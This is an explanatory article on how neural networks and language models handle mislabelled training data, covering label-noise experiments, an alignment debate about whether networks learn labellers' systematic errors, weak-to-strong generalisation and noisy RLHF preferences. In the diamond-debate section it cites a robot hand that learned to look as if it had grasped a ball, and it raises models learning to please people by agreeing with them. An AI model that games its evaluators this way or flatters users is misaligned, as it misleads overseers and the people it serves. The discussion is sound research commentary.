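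A network can learn the right rule and still give wrong answers. Liu and Lu's larger networks fitted their training answers even when 80% of them were wrong, and did badly on new sums. Networks that learn this task represent the numbers as waves. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, the network got nearly every new sum right. It had learned the rule, but the memorised answers were overriding it. This repair depended on knowing what a correct solution looks like. A more general method, which sorted whole neurons into those that hold the rule and those that hold the exceptions, worked less well.

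Once Liu and Lu's networks were large enough to fit every label, making them even larger generally improved their answers to new sums, although a bigger network can memorise more. Arpit and colleagues also needed larger networks for the best results on MNIST when some of the data was noise. They suggested that spare capacity lets a network store the exceptions where they don't interfere, but saw no such benefit from larger networks with random labels on CIFAR-10.

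### A hundred random labels for each clean one

The best-known evidence that networks can withstand noise is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017). They kept every correctly labelled image and, for each one, added up to 100 examples with labels drawn at random from all the classes. In the main experiments these extra examples were copies of the same image, so a single picture of a 4 might appear 101 times with conflicting labels. No network could memorise all the labels, because they contradicted one another.

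Of the 101 labels for a handwritten 4 in MNIST, one is certain to be "4" and the other 100 are spread evenly over the ten digits, so about ten of those are also "4". This gives about 11 correct labels and about 10 for each of the nine wrong digits. The network only has to learn which label is most common, and that is still "4" even though about 90 of the labels are wrong.

The labels on a single image wouldn't reliably identify the right digit, because chance moves each count by about three. But MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit. Together, the 4s have roughly 66,000 "4" labels and 60,000 for each other digit, and chance moves those totals by only a few hundred. A network that treats similar images alike can therefore find the right answer easily.

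| Images | Random labels per clean one | Share of labels that are right | Share for each wrong class | Best accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 classes) | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's top five guesses. The test is also easier than it looks because, with 1,000 classes, the right label is about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. The network's design also mattered. On MNIST at the highest noise level, a convolutional network, a type designed for images, reached the 91% in the table, while a single-layer network reached only 40%.

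Rolnick and colleagues checked whether repeating the images had made the task easier. They trained one network on 2,500 clean examples plus noisy copies of them, and another on the same clean examples plus different images with random labels. The two networks did equally well. Mislabelled images from outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes did about half as much damage, and images of pure static did almost none.

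Real mistakes are seldom spread evenly over the wrong classes, so Rolnick and colleagues also tested uneven noise on MNIST, with 20 random labels per clean one. An even spread gives each image about three right labels and two for each wrong digit. The researchers gradually skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until the two were nearly tied. It made little difference whether the favoured digit was one that networks easily confuse with the true one. Priebe and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. When all the wrong labels for a class went to a single other class, networks stayed accurate until about half the labels were wrong, well short of the 90% limit for evenly spread errors.

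### Why random labels cancel

The arithmetic of the cat photographs also explains how a network can learn from 11 labels against 10. Suppose an untrained network gives each digit a probability of 10%, and it sees all 101 labels for a 4. The 11 labels that say "4" each push the score for "4" up by 0.9, and the other 90 each push it down by 0.1. The total is

11 × 0.9 − 90 × 0.1 = 0.9.

The one clean label alone would also have pushed the score up by 0.9. For any wrong digit, the total is 10 × 0.9 − 91 × 0.1 = −0.1, which is again the same as for the clean label alone, so the 100 random labels cancel out exactly. Averaged over the 101 examples, the push is 101 times weaker than with clean data but in the same direction.

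Once the network starts to favour the right digit, the random labels do have an effect, which is to pull its probabilities back towards equality. Rolnick and colleagues write the average training loss with α random labels per clean one, up to a constant factor, as

−log *p*(right class) − α × (average of log *p* over all classes).

The first term is smallest when the network is certain of the right class, and the second is smallest when it gives every class the same probability. On MNIST with α = 100, the best compromise gives the right digit a probability of about 10.9% and each of the others 9.9%, so the network's top answer is still right even though its confidence is low.

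The cancellation is exact only on average. Networks in these experiments learned from batches of 128 examples. With 100 noisy labels for each clean one, a batch contains only one or two clean labels, so any single update is mostly noise. Larger batches helped, and so did a lower learning rate, which makes each update smaller so that the noise averages out over more of them. When Rolnick and colleagues trained directly on the formula above, which amounts to an infinitely large batch, accuracy didn't fall at all as α rose.

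All of this assumes that the wrong labels don't favour one answer. Rolnick and colleagues say they assume that an unknown random process produces the errors, not an adversary. An adversary could overturn the MNIST result at 100 to 1 by changing one label in 101. Changing a "4" to a "9" would leave ten labels for "4" and eleven for "9", and averaging over more images would only make the network more confident in the wrong answer.

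### Adding noise and replacing clean labels

Even harmless noise increases the amount of data needed. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Including the random labels, the training set grew from about 22,000 examples to 510,000.

The inverse-square rule for random flips predicts nearly this result. Adding α random labels per clean one shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers by a factor of 1 + α, so the total number of examples should grow as (1 + α)² and the number of clean ones as 1 + α. Raising α from 10 to 50 should therefore require 4.6 times as many clean labels, and the experiment needed five times as many.

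Rolnick and colleagues kept all their clean labels and added noisy ones, whereas most studies of noise replace clean labels with noisy ones. Suppose a company has 50,000 correctly labelled photographs. If it adds 500,000 with random labels, about 91% of its data is random but it still has all 50,000 clean labels. If it instead replaces 90% of its original labels with random ones, the proportion of noise is almost the same but only 5,000 clean labels remain. On CIFAR-10, Rolnick and colleagues' best network kept 85% accuracy under roughly the first condition, while Liu and colleagues list 42.7% for ordinary training under the second. The two networks differed, so the comparison is rough, but Rolnick and colleagues also concluded from their own experiments that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining wrong ones.

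The figure of 100 random labels for each clean one therefore applies to a developer who can collect almost unlimited cheap data, say from the web. If a hospital can afford only 5,000 diagnoses, however, each wrong one takes the place of a right one. Even for the developer, clean labels are always better than the same number of noisy ones, and someone still has to check the test set by hand.

### Language models

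Language models can go through the same two stages. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000 the model correctly answered nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end it had memorised nearly every training answer, including wrong ones, but was still nearly perfectly accurate on new sums.

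The model still worked out the correct answer even where it had memorised a wrong one. For the mislabelled problems, Du and colleagues could read the first digit of the true sum from the second-to-last layer about half the time, and the memorised digit only about a tenth of the time. In the final layer, the memorised digit almost completely replaced the true one. They traced part of the change to individual neurons. For example, the model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, which is actually 7564. The response of one neuron that normally responds strongly to sums in that range had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 on this problem, while its responses elsewhere kept much the same overall pattern. Memorising had made small local exceptions to the rule, similar to the spikes in benign overfitting.

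Du and colleagues used small models, trained them from scratch, and kept the noise between 2% and 10%. They expect accuracy on new problems to collapse if the noise rises far enough. Developers more often fine-tune, meaning that they take a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text and train it further on a specific task. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests three older models this way, with up to 40% of the labels replaced. One task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative:

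| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

All three models tolerated most of the label errors at a 20% error rate but lost a good deal of accuracy at 40%, even though most labels were still correct. At 40%, Qwen2 scored below the 70% it had reached before fine-tuning. In theory, learning from two classes with a 40% flip rate requires about 25 times as much data as learning from clean labels, and the models got no extra data.

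The results are uneven. Llama-2 did slightly better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none. On a question-answering test, where the researchers swapped in answers to other questions, its score fell from 86 to 52 at 30% noise but was 74 at 40%. These differences are probably partly due to chance in individual training runs, so the results call for caution. Translation scores fell less. With 40% of the reference translations replaced by unrelated sentences, the two larger models lost only about two points on the standard quality score, from 52 to 50 for Llama-2 and from 45 to 43 for Qwen2. Spelling mistakes in the input made little difference on most tests, even at 40% of examples.

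The findings from image networks therefore partly hold for fine-tuned language models. These models can tolerate a moderate amount of random error, but even with pretraining they need more data as the noise grows. These tests also flipped labels at random, which is the easy case. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial random errors but lost much of its accuracy when the errors depended on the text, as people's mistakes usually do.

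## Whether networks learn the intended rule or the labeller's mistakes

A network that memorises Ana's mistakes can still learn what dogs look like, because nothing connects one of her mistakes to the next. Ben's mistakes all involve black dogs, so a network could learn a rule that includes his mistakes. In 2022 several alignment researchers argued about which outcome to expect, using the example of a robot that its developers want to care about diamonds.

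### The argument about diamonds

Alex Turner's essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* imagines a robot whose network has already learned about the world from recorded data and from imitating people. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other objects put in a diamond's place. Turner expects the updates to strengthen simple links between what the network already recognises and what it does, such as "if a diamond is near, move towards it". Turner calls such a learned influence a shard. If a trainer accidentally rewards the robot while it is turning away from a wall, it may become slightly more inclined to turn at walls. Turner accepts this as long as it is rare, because the robot needs a strong diamond shard but can have other shards too.

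In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth called one of Turner's assumptions a fatal flaw. Turner had written that the presence of a diamond "perfectly" separates the rewarded cases from the others, but people don't label perfectly. Wentworth argued that the network would therefore end up learning the labelling process, meaning whatever makes the trainers give a reward. Once the network could represent that process, training would strengthen this representation more than the diamond shard, because it also matches the reward in the cases that the trainers get wrong, which the diamond shard does only by chance.

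Quintin Pope disagreed. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduces him as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory, the account of learned values that Turner's essay uses. His main premise was that it is very hard for a learner to infer a distant cause of its own training. People learn about the brain's reward circuitry from neuroscience books, not by reflecting on what they have enjoyed, and even neuroscientists don't usually make stimulating it their goal in life. Pope added that gradient descent, the standard training method, will readily memorise exceptions to a simple rule even when it could have found a more complex rule that covers them.

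Wentworth partly accepted this but replied that the network can pick up a simple pattern in the labeller's errors without understanding the labeller. Wentworth's example was an early human-feedback experiment in which people judged whether a simulated robot hand had grasped a ball. The system learned to hold the hand in front of the ball, so that it only appeared to have grasped it. The system didn't need to know anything about people or cameras, because the people watching rewarded a hand position that happened to fool them.

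Pope agreed that something like this happens, but expected the network to learn many overlapping versions of "diamond" rather than swap the right one for a wrong one. If the trainers rewarded cut stones more readily than rough ones, the robot would want diamonds in general and cut diamonds most. Wentworth doubted the mixture would stay balanced, and suggested a shard's weight grows exponentially with how much of the reward it predicts correctly. If each mislabelled case doubled the relative weight of the mistaken shard, ten such cases would make it about a thousand times as strong as the right one. Wentworth later said the exponential form wasn't obvious and the argument didn't depend on it.

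Turner, by contrast, expected "a rather smooth relationship" between the quality of the labels and the strength of the desired value, except when the labels are very poor. Suppose trainers reward 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones. Turner could think of no worse result than a mild preference for cut gems. Wentworth pointed out that these errors only withhold deserved rewards, whereas the dangerous errors reward something unwanted, such as a convincing fake diamond. Turner replied that most other rewards would have nothing to do with fakes, but became somewhat more worried about such errors and agreed that developers might need considerable skill to give good rewards.

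They also disagreed about which concept is easier to learn. Turner argued that the robot already has the concept of a diamond when the rewards begin, but has never encountered the labelling process. Wentworth answered that the desired value is more complicated than "diamond", because it also involves approaching or producing one, and the network has to build it from simpler concepts. A simple error in the labels might be no harder to build, and "good enough to fool most people" could be as natural a concept as "diamond".

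### A test that could settle it

A program trained on Ben's labels could learn the true rule and memorise his 200 mistakes as exceptions, or it could learn to label dogs as dogs unless they are black. Both fit all 10,000 training photographs but give opposite answers for every new black dog, so testing the program on new photographs of black dogs would show which it had learned.

They can be compared by the length of their shortest descriptions. Recording which 200 of the 10,000 photographs are exceptions takes about 1,400 bits. Adding a clause about black fur to the rule takes far fewer if the program already recognises black fur. Recording Ana's 3,000 mistakes would take about 8,800 bits, and no clause could replace the list. A learner that always chose the shortest description would therefore learn Ben's rule from his labels and the true rule from Ana's.

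Both sides can accept those two cases. Turner guessed that the effect of errors is proportional to their share "for that kind of situation", and in Ben's case that share is 100% for black dogs. The harder cases are errors with a complicated pattern, such as those of a labeller who misjudges blurred photographs late on Fridays. Wentworth's original claim implies that a network will eventually learn even this kind of pattern, while Pope's implies that it will usually memorise the errors.

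The number of examples matters too. Turner imagined between 50 and 1,000 labelled episodes. A pattern that affects 2% of episodes would appear about once in 50, too rarely to learn from, but about 20 times in 1,000.

Arpit and colleagues found that training favours simple rules at first, and *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) presents further evidence. This preference supports Turner's argument if "diamond" is the simplest concept that fits the rewards, and Wentworth's if the pattern in the errors is just as simple.

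### Errors in one place and errors spread out

If networks memorised patterned errors in the same way as random ones, it wouldn't matter where the errors fell. Oyen and colleagues tested this by varying how wrong labels were placed in artificial clusters of points, with 100 training points per class.

In one version, every point was equally likely to be mislabelled, but each mislabelled point got the most plausible wrong label for its position. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those with class-dependent errors, which ignore position. Errors did more harm when a point's position affected whether its label was wrong. Of these, errors near the border between two classes did less harm than errors on the clearest examples. A wrong label near a border can shift the border a little, but a cluster of wrong labels deep inside a class can create a new border where none should be.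 Black dogs are a cluster of the second kind because they are not ambiguous.

Oyen and colleagues tested two methods for handling wrong labels: CleanLab, which removes examples whose labels look wrong, and Co-teaching, which trains two networks together and gives less weight to suspect examples. Both helped when 10% of the labels were wrong. At higher rates, CleanLab made little difference and Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training, probably because these methods detect labels that don't fit the pattern around them, and errors that are concentrated enough form a pattern of their own.

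Results were weaker on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, Oyen and colleagues compared labelling errors that depended only on an image's class with errors that also depended on how closely the image resembled other classes. The figures below are accuracies on correctly labelled test images when 40% of the training labels were wrong, with the wrongly labelled images in each class assigned to one of two other classes.

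| Training method | Errors depend on class only | Errors also depend on the image |
|---|---|---|
| CleanLab | 86.3% | 84.3% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of images and their labels) | 86.3% | 78.3% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy (a noise-tolerant training objective) | 82.7% | 77.7% |
| Co-teaching | 71.3% | 67.8% |

With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between the two kinds of error. When 40% were wrong and all the errors for a class went to a single other class, symmetric cross-entropy was 17 points more accurate with image-dependent errors, while the other three methods were one to four points less accurate. The experiments on artificial data points therefore support Wentworth more clearly than those on photographs. Accuracy is also an indirect measure, since it can fall even if the network hasn't learned the pattern in the errors.

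### One false rule or many different mistakes

Researchers have fine-tuned language models, known as quirky models, to make a consistent mistake whenever a cue, such as a particular name, appears in the prompt. A network can therefore learn a labeller's mistakes as a rule when a cue marks the cases they apply to.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) studied what happens without such a cue. He trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems, half with correct solutions and half with wrong ones. The mistakes were random in some training sets, while in others every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

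Krestnikov scored a model by dividing the probability it gave to the correct solution by the total probability it gave to that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have written. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The scores below are for a model with 474 million parameters, on problems that weren't in its training data.

| How the training data chose the wrong answer | Share for the right answer |
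|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| By one false rule for each type of problem | 49.9% |
| By the last digit of one number in the problem | 43.4% |
| By the last digits of two numbers, added together | 49.2% |
| By the last digits of three numbers, added together | 48.8% |
| By a sum involving every number in the problem | 54.8% |
| No wrong answers | 97.2% |

The model gave the single false rule as much weight as the true one on new problems. It had learned the mistake as a rule, as Wentworth would expect. It gave random mistakes somewhat less weight than the truth, which fits Pope's view that networks treat them as exceptions.

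The sum involving every number is the most informative case for the dispute. The problem fully determined those errors, so a perfect learner could have predicted each one. But none of Krestnikov's models learned the pattern, and the right answer did about as well as it did against random errors. A systematic error can therefore act like a random one if its pattern is too hard for the network to learn. This counts against Wentworth's original claim about the whole labelling process, but not against the narrower claim about simple patterns. A more capable network might also learn a pattern that a weaker one missed, though the three main results (for random errors, one false rule and one digit) barely changed in models up to 3.08 billion parameters.

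The model still preferred the right answer to the planted mistake, giving it 65% of the probability when the two were compared directly. The score fell below half, to 43.4%, because the model also spread probability over other wrong answers of the same kind. Krestnikov couldn't tell whether the model had moved towards the false system or had just become less sure of the right answer.

Simplicity alone also predicted the results poorly. In smaller models with 86 million parameters, Krestnikov tested a false rule that changed the first multiplication in a problem by an amount looked up in a table. If networks favoured short descriptions, the probability of the right answer should have risen as the table got longer. Instead, it was 55.6% with one entry in the table, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with sixteen and 51.3% with sixty-four. The one-entry version is about as simple as a false rule can be,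 yet the models still favoured the right answer, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. He also withdrew an earlier claim that the preference for truth grows with the length of the false rule. The comparison in bits explains why Ben's labels are riskier than Ana's, but it can't predict how a network will handle every patterned error.

The mistakes also affected what the models wrote. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with a single false rule, although both training sets were half wrong.

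These results also bear on Turner's smooth relationship. When there were four different random errors for every right solution, the models gave the right one 36% of the probability, while copying frequencies would have given it 20%. With a single false rule, the models followed the majority, preferring the false answer in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the training solutions and in 90% when it made up 80%. Nakkiran and Bansal's network also fits a smooth relationship, since it called about 30% of new cats "objects" after training on data that mislabelled about 30% of cats in the same way. But a smooth change in probability can produce a sudden change in behaviour when a system always acts on its most probable answer. If the probability of a false answer rises from 49% to 51% for some kind of case, the system goes from always right to always wrong on those cases.

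### Students that do better than their teachers

Turner's argument relied on the robot already having the concept of a diamond. Weak-to-strong generalisation tests a similar idea by training a stronger model on a weaker model's labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. In a passage quoted in a forum post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, they argue that the strong model should already have good internal representations of the task, so the supervisor only has to bring out what it knows.

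The procedure uses three models. Researchers train a weak teacher on correct labels and have it label new examples, mistakes included. They train a strong student on the teacher's labels, and train another copy of the strong model on correct labels to show what it could have achieved. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own experiments of this kind, gives the usual measure as

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

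where the ceiling is the score of the copy with correct labels. If the teacher scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the student scores 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly, errors and all, would recover none of it.

Burns and colleagues found that students usually did better than their teachers. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when they trained it on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, from 2019. To achieve this, they had to add a term to the training objective that favours the student's own confident predictions, even when these conflict with the teacher's. Ordinary training left the students far short of their full ability. The results favour Pope and Turner because the student didn't simply learn the process that produced its labels. They also show that the teacher's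 errors did lasting damage when training did nothing to counter them.

Theorists have since proposed several reasons why students improve on their teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations by their assumptions. Some assume that the student can represent more than the teacher. Others assume that its training discourages it more strongly from fitting every detail, or stops before it has copied the teacher's errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses a case where stopping early can help. With plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can make it worse, much as networks memorise random errors after learning the right rule.

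How much a student network improves on its teacher varies widely. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes simple networks in which the student's error shrinks as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. The paper also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all.

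In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) relate the student's expected gain to its misfit, which is how much it disagrees with the teacher. They find a gain more likely when the student comes close to the teacher's posterior mean, roughly the average answer of all the teachers that the same training could plausibly have produced. This average cancels mistakes that only some of those teachers would make but keeps the ones they would all make, just as a vote among 25 people who share Ben's belief about black dogs would repeat his mistake.

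### Which mistakes a student inherits

If students filter out some errors and keep others, the most accurate teacher isn't always the best one. Suppose a student can only predict house prices by fitting a straight line to floor area. One teacher's estimates are 10% too high for even-numbered houses and 10% too low for odd-numbered ones. Another's are correct for small houses but up to 5% too high for large ones. The second teacher is more accurate, but the student will learn more from the first. House numbers have nothing to do with floor area, so the first teacher's errors cancel out, while the second teacher's errors tilt the student's line.

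*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a general version of this for students that can express only part of what their teachers do. Only the part of a teacher's error that the student can express affects what it learns. Choosing how much to trust each teacher by its overall error, rather than by the part the student will inherit, can therefore make the student's error larger than necessary by an arbitrarily large factor. The best teacher may also differ from one student to another.

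Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers with a misleading habit. In one of their datasets, most water birds appear on water and most land birds on land, so a teacher can come to rely on the background. The minority group consists of birds in the unusual setting, such as a duck in a forest. In a simplified mathematical model, with plenty of data and a student that represents backgrounds quite differently from its teacher, the student's gain is proportional to

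*k* + *D*[(*t* − *l*)² − (*u* − *l*)²].

The minority group's share is *l* in the teacher's training data, *u* in the photographs the teacher labels for the student, and *t* in the final test. *k* is the number of features the teacher uses to represent the background, and *D* measures how different the two groups look to the teacher.

When *u* equals *l*, the gain can't be negative, so the student outperforms its teacher even though the teacher has a systematic bias. But suppose the minority makes up 40% of the teacher's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test data. The bracket is then 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08. With *k* = 1, the student does worse than its teacher if *D* is above 12.5, even with more photographs.

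The formula also predicts that a biased teacher's student can benefit less from balanced data. If the minority makes up 5% of the teacher's data and half of the test, the bracket is about 0.2 when the student's photographs have the same 5% share, and zero when half of them come from the minority. Liu, Dong and Lei saw this on all four of their image datasets. Students outperformed their biased teachers when trained on equally unbalanced photographs, but the advantage shrank as the photographs became more balanced. A plausible reason is that a balanced set contains many more of the birds that the teacher gets wrong, so the student sees more examples of the teacher's mistake. Similarly, a student would learn Ben's rule more thoroughly if half of the photographs he labelled for it showed black dogs.

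The researchers reduced the problem by retraining each student on the examples it was most confident about, with a training objective that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less harshly. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, and accuracy on the worst-performing group of birds rose by 21% in relative terms. When the teacher was biased and the student's photographs were balanced, the selection tended to drop minority examples, where the teacher's labels were least reliable. All the students used image networks that had already learned good general features, and the training changed only the final layer. They therefore had the sort of head start that Turner imagined for the robot.

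A strong model may be more likely to learn the mistakes of human supervisors than those of weak models. A weak model often errs because it can't represent the task well, and a strong model trained on its labels may have no simple way to reproduce those errors. People make some mistakes that are easy to describe, such as preferring an answer that agrees with them. Human writing contains many examples of people being pleased by agreement, so a language model trained on it could already have the concept it needs to learn that mistake.

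## Noisy human preferences and the reward models trained on them

Chatbots learn much of their manner from people's choices between pairs of replies. If many people like being agreed with, the training signal includes that preference as well as their careless mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model, which turns the choices into scores, also lets us calculate the effect of those mistakes.

### What random flips do to the scores

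If *p* is the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B, the model sets the difference between their scores equal to the log-odds of *p*:

*r*_A − *r*_B = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Suppose A leads B by 2 points, so that people prefer it 88% of the time, but raters record the opposite of what they prefer with probability *h*. The formula for frequencies under random flips applies here too, so the records show A winning with probability

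*h* + (1 − 2*h*)*p*.

At a 30% flip rate this is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.88, or about 0.65, which corresponds to a lead of only 0.63 points. A still comes out ahead, as the better reply does at any flip rate below 50%, but most of its margin has gone. Larger margins lose an even greater share:

| True margin | How often people prefer A | How often the records show A winning, with 30% flips | Margin the records imply |
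|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 2 | 88% | 65% | 0.63 |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 0.83 |

When 30% of labels are flipped, no reply can win more than 70% of its comparisons, so the implied margin never exceeds 0.85. A poor reply 2 points behind A and a disastrous one 5 points behind therefore look almost equally bad when compared with A. But comparing those two replies directly would imply a gap of 0.76, so no single set of scores fits all three pairs, and the reward model can only fit them approximately.

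When the reward margin between two replies shrinks, the policy favors the better one less strongly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β. It multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the policy starts out equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.5. It would then choose A 98% of the time with the true margin of 2, but only 78% of the time with the noisy margin of 0.63.

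A developer could partly compensate for the smaller margins by weakening the penalty, but no single value of β restores them all, because label flips shrink large margins more than small ones. A weaker penalty also magnifies any other errors in the reward model.

### How noisy preference data is

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) collected published estimates of preference noise and put the usual rate at 20% to 40%. Crowd workers judging chatbot answers had rates between 19% and 37%, and most figures for reward models and AI judges were similar.

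Such estimates often come from comparing one judge with another, but disagreement isn't the same as error, and a comparison can't detect a mistake that both judges make. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 72.6% agreement among labellers at OpenAI and about 63% between researchers at Anthropic and their crowd workers. If two labellers each err independently at rate *h*, they disagree at rate 2*h*(1 − *h*). OpenAI's 27.4% disagreement would then mean that each labeller was wrong only 16% of the time. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, however, their crowd workers were wrong about 37% of the time.

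People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated 74% of their choices where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Someone with fixed preferences who chose the wrong reply by mistake 20% of the time would also repeat 68% of their choices.

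*TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among three doctoral students and more than 90% among language models. Higher agreement doesn't mean the models are more accurate, since models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes.

### Slips and differences of opinion

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" only for variation that hides a true label, such as errors caused by inattention or unclear instructions. It treats disagreement as information worth keeping when a judgement depends on personal beliefs or experience. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) finds that people often disagree about format, style, and whether and how a model should refuse a request.

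*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each kind. In the first, a user wants to move an appointment to 10 am and one reply moves it to 2 pm, so anyone who prefers that reply has probably made a mistake. In the second, one reply offers practical help and the other offers reassurance. Pan and colleagues accept that neither quality always matters more, but they count a vote for reassurance as noise when the "true" preference is for practical help, even though a person who wanted comfort wouldn't call that vote a mistake.

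We can't tell from the records alone whether a label was a slip or a real preference. Suppose 60% of them favour the practical reply. If nobody slipped, 40% of people wanted reassurance and the correct margin is 0.4 points. But the records would look the same if 75% of people wanted practical help and 30% of the records were flips, which would make the correct margin 1.1 points, or if everyone wanted practical help and 40% were flips, which would make it unlimited. Pan and colleagues note that noise rates for individual items generally can't be worked out from noisy labels alone.

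Automatic tools can only estimate which preference labels are wrong. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the tool Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of the labels in one safety dataset, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of Reddit replies. If all the flagged labels in SHP were wrong, the dataset would be barely more accurate than chance. More likely, many of the flagged labels record tastes that the tool's model couldn't predict. A low rate doesn't prove that the labels are good either. Cleanlab flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which came from a language model, and a labeller with a consistent bias is easy to predict, so few of its wrong labels may be flagged.

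Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the models' average preference contradicted the human label in about a quarter of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the label in only 16% of the 500 validation pairs where the average preference contradicted it most strongly, and in 96% of the 500 where the average preference matched it most strongly. Flipping the most strongly contradicted labels improved reward models trained later, so many of those labels were probably wrong. But where the models had almost no preference, GPT-4 agreed with the label 54% of the time. Such pairs may have no right answer. In one, a user wants a running routine and both replies only ask what kind.

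Discarding doubtful preference pairs can still help. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) grouped pairs by how steadily a reward model learned them. It treated both the contradictory and the ambiguous pairs as noise, including many that people also found hard. On harmlessness prompts, a policy won 64% of its comparisons when the reward model was trained only on steadily learned pairs, and 40% when the reward model was trained on the full dataset.

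Removing inconsistent annotators may change the training target. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of the removed answers never expressed a real preference. If those answers did express real preferences, the filter would replace one group's values with another's.

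### Training on flipped preferences

In 2024, two teams measured how much of this noise training could tolerate. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, randomly swapped the preferred and rejected replies in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy mostly held until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. At 30%, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities drifted towards 50%. This matches the flip formula. Accuracy depends only on which reply scores higher, so it can stay steady while the gap between the scores shrinks.

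Reporting accuracy as a percentage of the best accuracy makes the result look better than it is, because random guessing is right half the time. If a model's best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it means being right about 55% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also suggested that better datasets tolerate more noise. Zhang, Jing and colleagues later got a different result with a 3-billion-parameter model. Flipping 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF lowered accuracy on an outside benchmark only from 67% to 64%, while flipping the same share in Skywork, a carefully curated dataset, lowered it from 84% to 61%.

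Gao and colleagues studied how noise affects policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They treated a large reward model's preferences as correct, which let them add errors at any rate they chose. They then measured how often the trained policy beat the model it started from. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the policy somewhat at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the policy worse than the starting model.

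The flip formula may explain why the decline steepens. Small margins shrink in proportion to 1 − 2*h*, so the first ten points of noise remove a fifth of a margin, the step from 30% to 40% removes half of what is left, and the step from 40% to 50% removes the rest. With a fixed number of pairs, chance variation eventually hides the margin. More data can help, as with Ana's labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still found the same trend with scale when 33.6% of 300,000 labels were wrong, though under the theory the trend needs more comparisons to appear.

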